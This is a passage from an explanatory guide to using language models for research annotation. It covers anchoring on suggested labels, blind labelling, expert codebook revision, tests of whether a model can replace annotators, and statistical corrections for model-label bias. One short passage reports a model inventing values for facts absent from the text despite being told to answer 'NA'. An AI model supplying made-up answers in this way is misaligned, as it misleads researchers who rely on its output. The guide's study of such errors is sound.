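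Suggestions inflate agreement between reviewers too, because two people who accept the same wrong suggestion agree perfectly.

### When suggestions help

The best case for having people check a model's labels comes from the Global Terrorism Database, a research archive of attacks around the world. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared annotation for the database by people alone, by a model alone, and by people who could see the model's answers.

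The first step is to sort news reports into groups that describe the same event. On its own, GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, reproduced only 203 of the experts' 371 groups, even with the best method. The model was more useful in the next step, where trained annotators recorded nine facts about each event, such as the country, the target and the number of people killed. They worked 25% faster when they could see the model's answers, and adopted about 60% of them. They accepted the suggested country 92% of the time, but the suggested location, which was more vaguely defined, only 40% of the time.

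Anchoring seems to have been weaker here than in the crowd experiment. Annotators who could not see the model's answers still matched them about 55% of the time, not far below the 60% that others adopted, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different measures. The annotators were also much better prepared, as all of them had at least a master's degree and a background in terrorism or political violence. The task probably helped as well, because a reader can find and confirm a country's name in a news report in seconds, whereas confirming a theme requires weighing the whole excerpt, which takes most of the effort of choosing one.

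Gu and colleagues also found that annotators agreed with each other more when they saw suggestions, and count this as a benefit. This is weak evidence of a benefit, for the reason given above, and they report no independent check of whether the assisted records were more accurate.

Suggestions are least helpful when the text doesn't contain the answer. In a test of other models, Claude Sonnet 4 supplied a value for 533 of the 726 facts that experts had marked as unavailable, although its prompt told it to answer "NA" in such cases. To reject an invented casualty figure, a reviewer has to read the whole text to confirm that it gives no figure, which takes as long as working without the suggestion.

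The size of the saving also depends on the form reviewers fill in. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and Kreuter had people check figures in tables of emissions data, where each answer was either right or wrong. Some reviewers only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to enter the correct ones. The second group made fewer corrections and missed more errors, apparently because each error they found meant more work. A project can avoid this problem by letting reviewers reject a suggestion with one click and having someone else supply the right answer. Reviewers with a negative attitude to AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, though they also changed more correct figures.

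Reviewers of such factual answers don't need to be experts. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) reports that non-experts greatly reduced the work left for specialists by settling doubtful model answers about companies' carbon emissions.

Suggestions can make annotations more varied. FrameNet is a project that marks the roles in a described situation, such as buyer and seller in a sale. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), FrameNet annotators who started from automatic annotations produced more annotations, and more varied ones, than annotators who started from scratch. The annotators with suggestions saved little time and followed the guidelines slightly less closely.

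### Labelling first and seeing the model's answer afterwards

A person who labels an item before seeing the model's answer can't be anchored by it. The model can still help, because wherever their labels differ, one of them may have made a mistake.

Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, describe how the language-learning company Duolingo does this. Its app gives sentences to fictional characters, and a child should not say "My wife is smart." Annotators therefore mark whether a sentence suggests that the speaker is, for example, an adult, a parent or a vegetarian. There are nine such labels, and the study covers 11 languages. The work went as follows:

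1. Annotators labelled a large collection of sentences without help from a model.
2. The researchers clarified the rules, using a model to summarise patterns in the labelled sentences and experts to decide what to adopt.
3. A model labelled part of the collection, and the researchers drew a sample with about twice as many mismatches as matches.
4. One trained annotator per language relabelled the sample under the clarified rules, again without seeing the model's answers.
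5. A senior expert audited random items and some of the remaining mismatches, and changed the annotator's label only if there was clear evidence against it.

Judged against the final labels, the original annotators rarely assigned a wrong label but missed many cases. Their precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, while their recall was often around 0.5. The model found some of the missed cases, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the annotators had not marked as suggesting a vegetarian speaker.

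People probably miss fewer labels than these figures suggest. The sample contained mostly mismatches, so it overrepresented human errors. The rules had also changed in the meantime. The label "adult", for example, had been widened to cover professional, financial and civic responsibilities, so some sentences counted as misses only under the new definition. Still, annotators who must consider several labels for thousands of sentences will overlook some, and a model is a good way to find them because it doesn't get tired.

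The model's answers could not simply replace the human ones, though, so someone had to resolve each mismatch. The model tended to react to single words, for example by marking the speaker as a parent when the sentence only mentioned somebody's mother. It also inferred relationships that the text did not support.

Blind labelling therefore takes the most expert time. Suppose a project has 1,000 items and each new label takes one unit of time. If suggestions save 25%, as in the terrorism database, checking takes 750 units. Blind labelling takes 1,000 units, plus time to resolve disagreements. If the expert and the model disagree on a fifth of the items, and resolving each mismatch takes as long as a new label, the total is 1,200 units, 60% more than checking. Duolingo kept costs down by using only one annotator per language, so Gao and colleagues could not measure how well two annotators would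 have agreed.

The second look can also bring anchoring back if annotators see the model's answer and reconsider their own. Project leaders should therefore save the first labels. Ideally, a different person settles the mismatches without knowing which label came from the model. Even then, a review of disagreements alone misses the items on which the person and the model made the same mistake.

### Turning expert judgments into rules

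Checking labels and labelling blind both improve one item at a time, which is slow when the problem is a missing rule. He et al., whose work on tutoring transcripts was discussed earlier, tested ways to improve the rules with a few hours of expert time.

They started from the first draft of the codebook, which defined 29 things that tutors do, such as particular ways of helping a student with a problem. Six models from different companies used it to label 6,595 tutor utterances that the experts had never seen. The researchers used vote entropy, described in the previous section, to find the utterances on which the models disagreed most and the labels involved. The two experts then contributed in three ways, in this order and one to two weeks apart:

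- **Editing rules.** GPT-5.6 Sol read the disputed utterances and proposed a new entry for each label. The experts accepted, rejected or rewrote the proposals for 12 labels.
- **Answering questions.** GPT-5.6 Sol looked for recurring problems in the disputed utterances and wrote six questions about each of another 12 labels. They asked, for example, what must be present for the label to apply and how to tell it from a similar one. The experts answered without seeing any transcripts.
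- **Labelling cases with reasons.** Each expert labelled 60 disputed utterances in context and explained each choice, without seeing the models' labels.

In the second and third methods, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the codebook using what the experts had provided. The six models then applied every version of the codebook to 4,032 other utterances, and the researchers compared the models' combined labels with the labels the two experts had agreed on.

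| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | | 53.4% |
| Revised by GPT-5.6 Sol alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited proposed rules | 0.9 hours | 52.0% or 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled cases with reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Revised by the experts over six months | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

The ranges come from using the same expert input in different ways. The experts themselves estimated the 300 hours, which include both labelling the data and revising the codebook.

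Editing proposed rules achieved almost nothing. He and colleagues suggest that without guidance a model can only guess which side of a boundary the experts would choose. The experts could have corrected wrong guesses, but a well-written rule may anchor its reader much as a suggested label does. Labelling real cases avoids this because the experts decide before anyone proposes a rule. It was also the least tiring method: the experts rated its mental effort at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 7 for the questions. But they found the questions best at raising distinctions they had not considered, so the questions may be useful early in a project.

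The 120 labels with reasons raised accuracy by 11.5 points over the first draft, or about 460 more correct labels among the 4,032 test utterances. In the same time, the experts could have corrected at most 120 test utterances by relabelling them directly. The advantage grows with the size of the archive, since applying the new rules takes no further expert time.

However, this does not show that three hours of work can replace six months. The experts had finished the six months before the experiment began, so the reasons they wrote drew on what they had learned. New experts might have given vaguer reasons or contradicted each other. The same two people had also produced the reference labels, so part of the gain may come from a closer description of their personal labelling habits.

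The comparison between methods is also confounded. The experts labelled cases last, after practising on the other two tasks, and their labels led to changes in 24 entries, while most versions of the question method changed 12. The number of entries changed does not explain the whole difference in scores, because the best version of the question method changed 25 and still scored more than four points lower than case labelling.

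Another possibility is that models follow instructions better when a model has written them. GPT-5.6 Sol's revision without expert input was no better than the first draft, which counts against this, but having it rewrite the experts' final codebook too would have been a stronger test. This was also a single project, and accuracy was modest throughout. Labels the models had often disagreed on improved the most, from an average F1 of 0.30 to 0.57, but remained unreliable.

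Duolingo's results support the general idea. Gao and colleagues gave models either the full rules or only a short definition of each label. GPT-4.1's F1, averaged over the nine labels, was 77% with the full rules and 63% with only the definitions. But all three models with comparable results did slightly worse with the full rules on whether a sentence was "serious", and DeepSeek V3 did worse on "vegetarian". The reference labels followed the same rules, so the test shows that models can apply written rules, but not that the rules are good. Duolingo now uses the same text as the annotators' guide and the basis of the prompt, and a job that took annotators about two weeks takes about three hours.

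### Revising prompts without reference labels

Many researchers write rules more casually, by reading some of the model's labels, changing the prompt, and repeating this until the output looks right. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) tested this method with 20 participants, mostly graduate students who used LLMs regularly but had little experience of annotation.

Each participant wrote a prompt for GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID-19 on a five-point scale, and revised it at least four times after reading the results. Participants then labelled 50 tweets themselves, and the researchers scored every version of each prompt against that participant's labels. After four revisions, accuracy had improved for 9 participants, fallen for 10 and stayed the same for one. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 55.3%.

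With 50 test tweets, each tweet is worth two percentage points, so many of the rises and falls could be chance. The overall result is what we would expect if the revisions made no difference. The participants were not experts, and sentiment is subjective, so agreement between them was low (average kappa 0.25). But each prompt only had to match the judgment of the person who wrote it, so disagreement between people can't explain the failure.

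Participants who saw 50 tweets per round improved more often than those who saw 10 (6 of 10 compared with 3 of 10). Those who could read the model's explanations improved less often than those who could not (2 of 8 compared with 7 of 12). The groups are too small to establish either difference. If the second one is real, the explanations may have led people to accept doubtful labels.

In the tutoring project, two methods that automatically revise prompts produced codebooks that did worse than the first draft when they had no reference labels. Someone who wants to improve a prompt should therefore first label a small set of items without seeing the model's answers, and keep a revision only if it does better on them. The final test needs a separate set of labelled items, as it does for a confidence threshold.

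### Choosing by type of error

The best use of an expert's time depends on what is going wrong:

| Problem | What to ask of experts |
|---|---|
| The model misreads details that a reader can quickly confirm in the text | Check its answers, or have trained non-experts do so |
| People overlook labels | Label blind, then compare with the model |
| The model repeats the same mistake at the boundary between two labels | Label disputed cases with reasons, then rewrite the rule |
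| Competent experts disagree about the item | Give several independent labels |
| Nobody knows how accurate the model is | Label a random sample blind |

It makes sense for experts to work on the rules first, because a new rule can change thousands of labels, including some that an expert has already checked. Sometimes the rule can be a narrower question, like the two in the TikTok study. Once the rules are stable, the model can relabel everything, and experts can turn to the items still in doubt.

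Different models can make the same mistake, and comparing their labels won't reveal it. So after experts have recorded their own labels for the audit sample, they should also write down the reasons for the errors they find.

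## Testing whether a model may replace annotators

Once the codebook and prompt are stable, project leaders have to decide whether the model's labels can replace human labels. A single figure, such as an accuracy of 85% or a kappa of 0.7, is not enough to decide this, though many leaders rely on one.

A model's accuracy of 85% is poor if trained people reach 95% on the same items, and very good if they reach 75%. The 85% is also an estimate, and if it comes from 100 items, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 91%. Even after a precise comparison with people, someone must still decide how much worse than a person the model may be, given that it costs far less.

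Results from other projects can't replace a test on the project's own task, because performance varies so much between tasks. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, had GPT-4 repeat 27 annotation tasks from social science datasets kept behind passwords, so the labels were unlikely to be in its training data. Median accuracy was 85%, but on nine tasks precision or recall was below 0.5. Two tasks that used the same political speeches had F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.81. GPT-4 is long outdated, but newer models' results also vary widely from task to task.

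### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues designed a test that includes a human baseline, a margin of error and a stated tolerance. At least three people label a random sample of items, and so does the model. The test then goes as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators whose label the model matched, and the share whose label the left-out annotator matched. (For numerical ratings, the test uses the distance from the others' ratings.)
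2. Calculate ρ_f, the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the left-out annotator, and ρ_h, the share on which that annotator did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_f > ρ_h − ε. The margin ε is how far the model may fall behind in return for being cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests (the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure).
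5. Calculate the winning rate ω, the share of annotators against whom the model succeeded. If ω is at least 0.5, the model passes.

The suggested margin is 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained annotators and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The t-test uses

t = (ρ_h − ρ_f − ε) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of items. To get s, score each item +1 if the person did better, −1 if the model did better and 0 for a tie, and take the standard deviation. A strongly negative t favours the model.

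Suppose three trained annotators, A, B and C, give yes-or-no labels to 100 items. They all agree on 78. A is the odd one out on 2 items, B on 6 and C on 14. With three annotators and only two possible labels, the model does worse than a given annotator only when it contradicts a unanimous panel, which happens on 10 items here. It does better only when that annotator is the odd one out and its label matches that of the other two.

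| Left out | Model better | Person better | ρ_f | ρ_h | t (ε = 0.15) | p | Model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | −1.87 | 0.032 | No |
| B | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −2.59 | 0.006 | Yes |
| C | 12 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −3.61 | 0.0002 | Yes |

The correction compares the three p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027, so the result against A is not significant. The model's winning rate is therefore 2/3, and it passes the test. With a margin of 0.10, it would succeed only against C and would fail the test.

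This model matches the majority label on 86 items, as often as C, the weakest annotator, and less often than A (98) or B (94). It passes because, with a margin of 0.15, the items on which it does worse than a person can outnumber those on which it does better by up to 15 per 100. The suggested margin for experts is 0.2, which allows a difference of 20. Calderon and colleagues justify this by the high cost of experts, but it makes the test most lenient where people are hardest to match. They accept other margins if the researcher gives reasons, including how serious mistakes would be. In their data, almost every model failed with margins below 0.05 and passed with margins above 0.3. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the results could therefore make almost any model pass or fail.

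They tried the test on ten datasets in January 2025, with six models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a plain prompt, the models passed in 25 of 56 combinations of model and dataset. All six are now old, but GPT-4o's results on five of the datasets still show why accuracy is a poor guide to the verdict:

| Task | Annotators | Pairs of people agreed | GPT-4o matched the majority | Winning rate |
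|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two words | Crowd workers | 33% | 38% | 0.50 |
| Emotional support in replies to queer teenagers | Experts | 69% | 63% | 0.75 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | Experts | 66% | 68% | 0 |
| Framing of climate news | Trained annotators | 79% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 86% | 90% | 0.90 |

GPT-4o passed with 38% accuracy on the first task, which had 16 labels, and failed with 68% on the third. The failure does not prove that it was worse than the experts, because the test may have had too little data to show that it was good enough. Each expert had only about 80 usable items, most with just one other expert's label for comparison.

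Each label needs its own test, because the result can also differ between questions about the same item. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

### When annotators do not share items

The Alternative Annotator Test needs the same people to label many of the same items. Crowd workers often label a handful each, and many public datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, present a version for such data, called AltRA-Test. It needs at least three human labels per item, but they can come from different people each time. It repeats these steps several hundred times:

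1. Draw a random sample of items, as large as the original, in which an item can appear more than once.
2. Draw three human labels for each item and calculate Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one of the three labels with the model's and calculate alpha again.
4. Take the change in alpha and add a margin of 0.1 × (1 − the human alpha).

The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions. With a human alpha of 0.70, the margin is 0.03, so alpha must stay above 0.67 after the swap.

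The test is less strict than it sounds because the remaining pair of people dilutes the model's effect, as in the earlier study that added models to a group of experts. If the model uses each label about as often as people do, the formulas imply that it can disagree with people up to 15% more often than they disagree with each other and still pass. For example, if two people differ on 20% of items, the model can differ from a person on up to 23%.

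Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When asked to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). The number rose to 95 (47%) when a pass under any of up to five prompting methods counted. This higher figure is somewhat inflated because each model had several chances to pass on the same items.

By this count, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, no more than the small open model Gemma 3 12B. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on the intensity of loneliness, the persuasiveness of arguments, the severity of hate speech or the quality of image captions. On loneliness, agreement among people had an alpha of 0.90, and swapping in a label from even the best model lowered it to 0.69.

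One dataset, of photographs in ten categories, had known right answers. The average person was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, although the task is much more clear-cut than most annotation.

The two tests often disagree. On the nine datasets where both could run, they gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases (a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.44). On irony detection, nine models passed AltRA-Test, but none passed the older test with a margin of 0.1. Without known answers, nobody can tell which verdicts were right. Researchers should therefore choose both the test and the margin in advance.

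### How many items to label

Calderon and colleagues require at least 30 items per annotator because the t-test is unreliable with fewer. In their data, models that could pass with a margin of 0.2 usually did so with 50 to 100 items, while a margin of 0.1 took 100 to 150.

Omar and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew whether the model was more accurate than the people. AltRA-Test passed 88% of the better models with 100 items and 98% with 200. It passed fewer than 5% of the worse ones at either size. With yes-or-no labels, it passed only 82% of the better models even with 200 items, so these labels need more items. In the real data, models that passed with 300 items typically needed about 110 to pass.

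A sample of about 100 items is a reasonable start for an overall verdict, but not for a rare category. If 5% of items belong to the category, the sample will contain about five of them, too few to estimate the model's sensitivity.

A small random sample can also be unrepresentative by chance. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by using other models to choose which items people label. The other models label the whole dataset, and the method measures how well the model under test agrees with them overall. It then draws 20 random samples and keeps the one in which agreement is closest to the overall figure. People label only that sample. Compared with simple random sampling, this reduced the average error in estimates of agreement between model and people by 18.7%, or achieved the same precision with about a third fewer human labels.

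The method assumes that a sample with typical agreement between models also has typical agreement between the model and people. This assumption could fail where models share mistakes that people don't make. Selecting the sample this way also undermines the usual confidence intervals, which assume a random sample. The method makes most sense for quick checks during development, with a random sample for the final test.

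### What a pass leaves open

Like any score based on human labels, both tests miss mistakes that the model and the people share. Omar and colleagues simulated people and models that tended to choose the same wrong label. Their test still separated models that made fewer errors than the people from worse ones, but a model that passed could still share the people's bias. When only the people had the bias, the test rejected 9% of the better models, so a model can fail because it is right where people are wrong.

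The result depends on which people the model is compared with, so passing against crowd workers is little evidence that it can replace experts. If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting less qualified annotators and testing whether the model agrees with the expert more than each of them does. A pass then shows that the model is a better substitute for the expert than those annotators, which means little if they were careless.

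When people hardly agree, a model can pass too easily. In the older test, if three people and the model choose four different labels, every comparison is a tie, and ties help the model pass. In simulations of AltRA-Test, a model that labelled at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs when the human alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend a human alpha of at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets had a lower alpha, so the passes on those datasets are weak evidence that the models' labels were useful.

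A model can pass on average while failing on a rare label. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. A model that answered "5" every time would tie on nearly all of these and pass. The small open model Mistral came close to doing this, and it did far better on consistency than the stronger models. Weighting items so that each label counts equally fixes the problem but reduces precision. With 89 items of one label and 11 of another, the weighted sample is only as informative as about 39 equally weighted items.

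A model may also pass against a whole pool of annotators but fail within one group of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed AltRA-Test against all 123 annotators, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. These failures were narrow, and even a suitable model may fail one of 13 tests, so they justify a closer look but don't support a firm conclusion.

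Finally, both tests compare the model with one annotator, but many researchers want it to replace the whole panel. A model exactly as good as one annotator would pass with enough items. Using it alone would still lose the accuracy gained by voting, which was nearly ten points in the earlier example of three annotators with independent errors.

### What to fix before the test

A test result applies only to the combination of codebook, prompt, model version and settings that was tested. The test items must be separate from those used to revise the prompt. Pangakis and Wolken refined each prompt on 250 labelled texts and scored the final version on 1,000 others. A smaller project can use the same division with fewer items. Its team should also record in advance the test, the margin, the annotators and the number of items they will label.

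A poor result may have several causes. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, distinguish four sources of measurement error: the guidelines, the human reference labels, the prompt and the model. They examined each in nine tasks from management research:

| Source of error | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | A single draft and a version revised over several rounds | Revision raised kappa between model and people by 0.1 to 0.5 on six tasks |
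| Human labels | Experts and crowd workers | Agreement among experts was higher by 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Prompt | Instructions in the system prompt and in the user prompt | No statistically significant difference |
| Model | Several leading models | No model was best on every task |

The gains from better guidelines are another reason to revise the codebook before comparing models.

### When to test again

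Companies update and withdraw their models, sometimes within months. Cheng and colleagues point out that this is a new problem for researchers. A project that loses its human annotators can train others with the same codebook, but nobody outside the company can run a withdrawn model again, and its successor may label differently. Researchers should therefore save the exact prompt, the model version and every label, so that others can at least check the analysis.

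How much a new test costs depends on what has changed:

| Change | What the new test needs |
|---|---|
| Model version or prompt | Run the model again on the held-out items; the human labels remain valid |
| Source, period or language of the texts | Human labels for a new sample |
| Definitions in the codebook | New human labels under the new definitions, even for the old items |

The first case is cheap, which is a good reason to keep the test items and each annotator's labels. But a project that tries many models or prompts on the same items and keeps the best will gradually overfit to those items, so it needs new ones from time to time.

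Cheng and colleagues also recommend choosing an open-weight model, which researchers can download and keep, as a backup. Whenever a closed model performed best on a task, at least one open model showed no statistically detectable difference from it. This does not establish that the two perform equally well, because a small sample can miss a real difference. Suppose two models label 150 documents, and exactly one of the models is right on 20% of them. A gap of seven percentage points in accuracy would then not be statistically significant. A better check, like the two replacement tests, would set a margin in advance and require evidence that the backup falls short of the best model by less than that margin.

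## Correcting conclusions drawn from model labels

A model can pass a replacement test and still lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. The test compares labels item by item, but most studies estimate a total or compare groups, and errors that are mostly in one direction can distort both results. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens.

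### How often the conclusions are wrong

One study used 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which gave 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour manifestos. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the same texts, once with the human labels and once with a model's labels. A model that labelled every text as the humans did would therefore have made no errors.

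| Error | Human labels | Model labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I (false positive) | No significant difference | Significant difference | 26% | 26% |
| Type II (missed effect) | Significant difference | No significant difference | 32% | 59% |
| Type S (wrong sign) | Significant difference | Significant, but in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Type M (wrong size) | Significant difference | Significant in the same direction, but larger or smaller | off by 41% on average | off by 77% on average |

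The Type I rate covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no difference, and the Type II and Type S rates cover the others. The overall risk gives both groups equal weight. For GPT-4o it is (26 + 32 + 4)/2, or 31%, about the best result. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels. All 18 models are from GPT-4o's time, so these rates do not describe current models.

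Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the two estimates may be almost identical, but the comparison still counts as a missed effect. Wrong conclusions were most common near the 0.05 threshold but remained common far from it. Closeness to the threshold also cannot explain significant results in the wrong direction.

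Baumann and colleagues also looked for features that predict a wrong conclusion, but could explain only 15% of the variation. About two thirds of the explained variation came from whether the analysis found a significant difference and how close the result was to the significance threshold. The task accounted for another 21%, and the model's F1 on the task for only 8%. In one case, a model with an F1 of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where people agreed perfectly, and models that passed the Alternative Annotator Test could still lead to them.

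Giving examples in the prompt, or more detailed instructions, accounted for about 0.1% of the explained variation. Once accuracy was held constant, these choices did little on average to lower the risk of a wrong conclusion, but a small change of wording could still reverse a particular result. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, this happened for 70%. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports the most favorable result can therefore find support for almost any hypothesis.

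Using only 100 human labels and no model gave a false positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% for uncorrected model labels. The researchers sum this up as 100 human labels beating 100,000 model labels. None of their datasets had more than 10,000 texts, but the comparison still holds because extra labels from the same model repeat the same errors. However, a method can also avoid false positives by rarely finding anything. Random labels had a false positive rate of only 8%, but they missed 93% of the real effects.

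### Results with newer models

Later studies have not repeated the whole exercise with current models, but three of them show that the problem persists.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, reanalysed a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 schoolchildren. Human graders' essay scores had given an effect of 0.44. Scores from eight LLMs gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35, all significant. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' scores did not give the effect closest to 0.44. They also reanalysed a study of how Russian state television reports economic news. Labels from some models supported the published finding that officials get credit for good news, while labels from others gave the opposite result.

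A simulation by Yang and Wang shows that an accurate annotator can distort a study's conclusions more than a less accurate one. The annotators looked for side effects in the notes of patients who had received either a new drug or an older one. The true effect of the new drug was 1.0.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random, on 15% of all notes | 85.0% | 0.62 |
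| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% with the older one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug, 30% with the older one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

As in the earlier hate speech examples, random errors only shrink the estimated difference between groups, while errors that depend on the group can make it too large or too small.

The clearest evidence about 2026 models comes from *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), which examines 1.25 million comments on news sites. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 12% of harmless comments without the word "you" as toxic, but 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single crowd worker, the figures were 6% and 10%. People address each other more often deep in a thread, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels show it falling by 0.12 points.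 In samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, Haiku's labels led to a different conclusion from the crowd's in 70% to 100% of cases. This error rate is not typical, because Yue and Vance studied a question that the bias strongly affects.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) tested 11 prompts and settings on 20 models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.8, using two tasks where the correct finding was "no effect". In the first, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, which none could be. In the second, they picked the day with fewer calories in 100 pairs of food diaries, where the second day was lower about half the time. A result counted as a false effect if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. This happened in 23 combinations of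 model and settings for the reviews and 44 for the diaries. About three quarters of these effects disappeared with the next model released.

The researchers therefore suggest that a team publicly register its prompt and analysis, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards. The team then cannot tune its prompt to that model, and the median wait would have been ten days. But the counts overstate the researchers' evidence of false findings. A significant result for the diaries would have needed about 59%, which only two combinations reached, and none of the five newest models crossed the 3% line for reviews. Running the next model also does not correct a bias that successive models share, such as the one with "you".

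### Correcting a total with an audit sample

Researchers who cannot trust the model's total can estimate how far off it is. Take the earlier model that estimates the share of hateful comments among 10,000 at 18% when the truth is 10%. Experts label a random audit sample of 500 without seeing its answers. In a typical sample they find 50 hateful comments, or 10%. The model flags 90 of the same 500, or 18%, of which 45 are hateful. The correction adds the average gap between expert and model to the model's overall share:

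corrected share = model's share of all comments + (experts' share of the audit − model's share of the audit)

= 18% + (10% − 18%) = 10%

In this example the result equals the experts' share, but the model's labels become useful when the sample has an unusual share of flagged comments. Suppose that by chance the audit contains 100 flagged comments, or 20%, instead of 90. Experts will then tend to find about 55 hateful comments, or 11%. Since the model labelled all 10,000 comments, the researchers know that flagged comments are overrepresented in the audit and can adjust for it.

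The full correction overdoes the adjustment, giving 18% + (11% − 20%) = 9%. Only half of the flagged comments are hateful, so two extra points of flagged comments add about one point of hateful ones. Giving the model's labels a weight of 0.49 works better:

11% + 0.49 × (18% − 20%) = 10%

The weight comes from how strongly the two labels vary together. Experts and the model both mark 9% of comments as hateful, and their overall shares are 10% and 18%:

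weight = covariance / variance of the model's label = (0.09 − 0.10 × 0.18) / (0.18 × 0.82) = 0.072 / 0.1476 = 0.49

The standard error shows the benefit. For the expert labels alone, the variance per comment is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090. For the full correction, what counts is the variance of the gap between expert and model. The gap is −1 for the 9% of comments that the model wrongly flags, +1 for the 1% that it misses and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.08² = 0.0936. With the weight, the variance is 0.090 − 0.072²/0.1476 = 0.0549. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives the standard errors:

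| Estimate | Typical result | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 18% | 0.4 points | 17.2% to 18.8% |
| 500 expert labels alone | 10% | 1.34 points | 7.4% to 12.6% |
| Full correction | 10% | 1.37 points | 7.3% to 12.7% |
| Correction with a weight of 0.49 | 10% | 1.05 points | 7.9% to 12.1% |

The model's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but it is far from the true value. The full correction fixes this but is no more precise than using the expert labels alone, because the model mislabels about as many comments as there are hateful ones. The weighted correction is as precise as about 820 expert labels alone would be, so using the model saves 39% of the expert work.

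That saving is the square of the correlation between the model's labels and the experts', here 0.62. With a correlation of 0.9, the saving would be 81%. These figures assume that the archive is much larger than the audit.

### Why the correction works for any model

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, generalise this idea in a method called design-based supervised learning (DSL). In their simulation, labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. DSL replaces each label with a "pseudo-outcome":

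Ỹᵢ = ĝᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − ĝᵢ)

Here Yᵢ is the expert label for item i, and ĝᵢ is a prediction of that label from the model's label and anything else known about the item. Rᵢ is 1 if experts labelled the item and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the item entered the audit. If an item has no expert label, the second term is zero and the pseudo-outcome equals the prediction.

Suppose each item has a 5% chance of entering the audit. Over many possible audits, an item gets ĝᵢ 95% of the time and ĝᵢ + 20 × (Yᵢ − ĝᵢ) the other 5%. Its average is

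ĝᵢ + 0.05 × 20 × (Yᵢ − ĝᵢ) = Yᵢ

The prediction cancels out however bad it is, so the method needs no assumptions about the model's errors. Every item must have some chance of entering the audit, and the researchers must know that chance, which they do if they drew the sample themselves. A better prediction only makes the estimate more precise.

Researchers fit the prediction on the expert labels. To keep an item's own label from influencing its prediction, they split the data into parts and predict each part using the expert labels from the others. In the hate speech example, 50% of flagged comments and 1.2% of unflagged ones are hateful, so the predictions are 0.50 and 0.012. The difference between them is the weight of 0.49. The pseudo-outcomes are:

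| Comment | Pseudo-outcome |
|---|---|
| Not audited, flagged | 0.50 |
| Not audited, not flagged | 0.012 |
| Audited, flagged, hateful | 10.5 |
| Audited, flagged, not hateful | −9.5 |
| Audited, not flagged, hateful | 19.8 |
| Audited, not flagged, not hateful | −0.23 |
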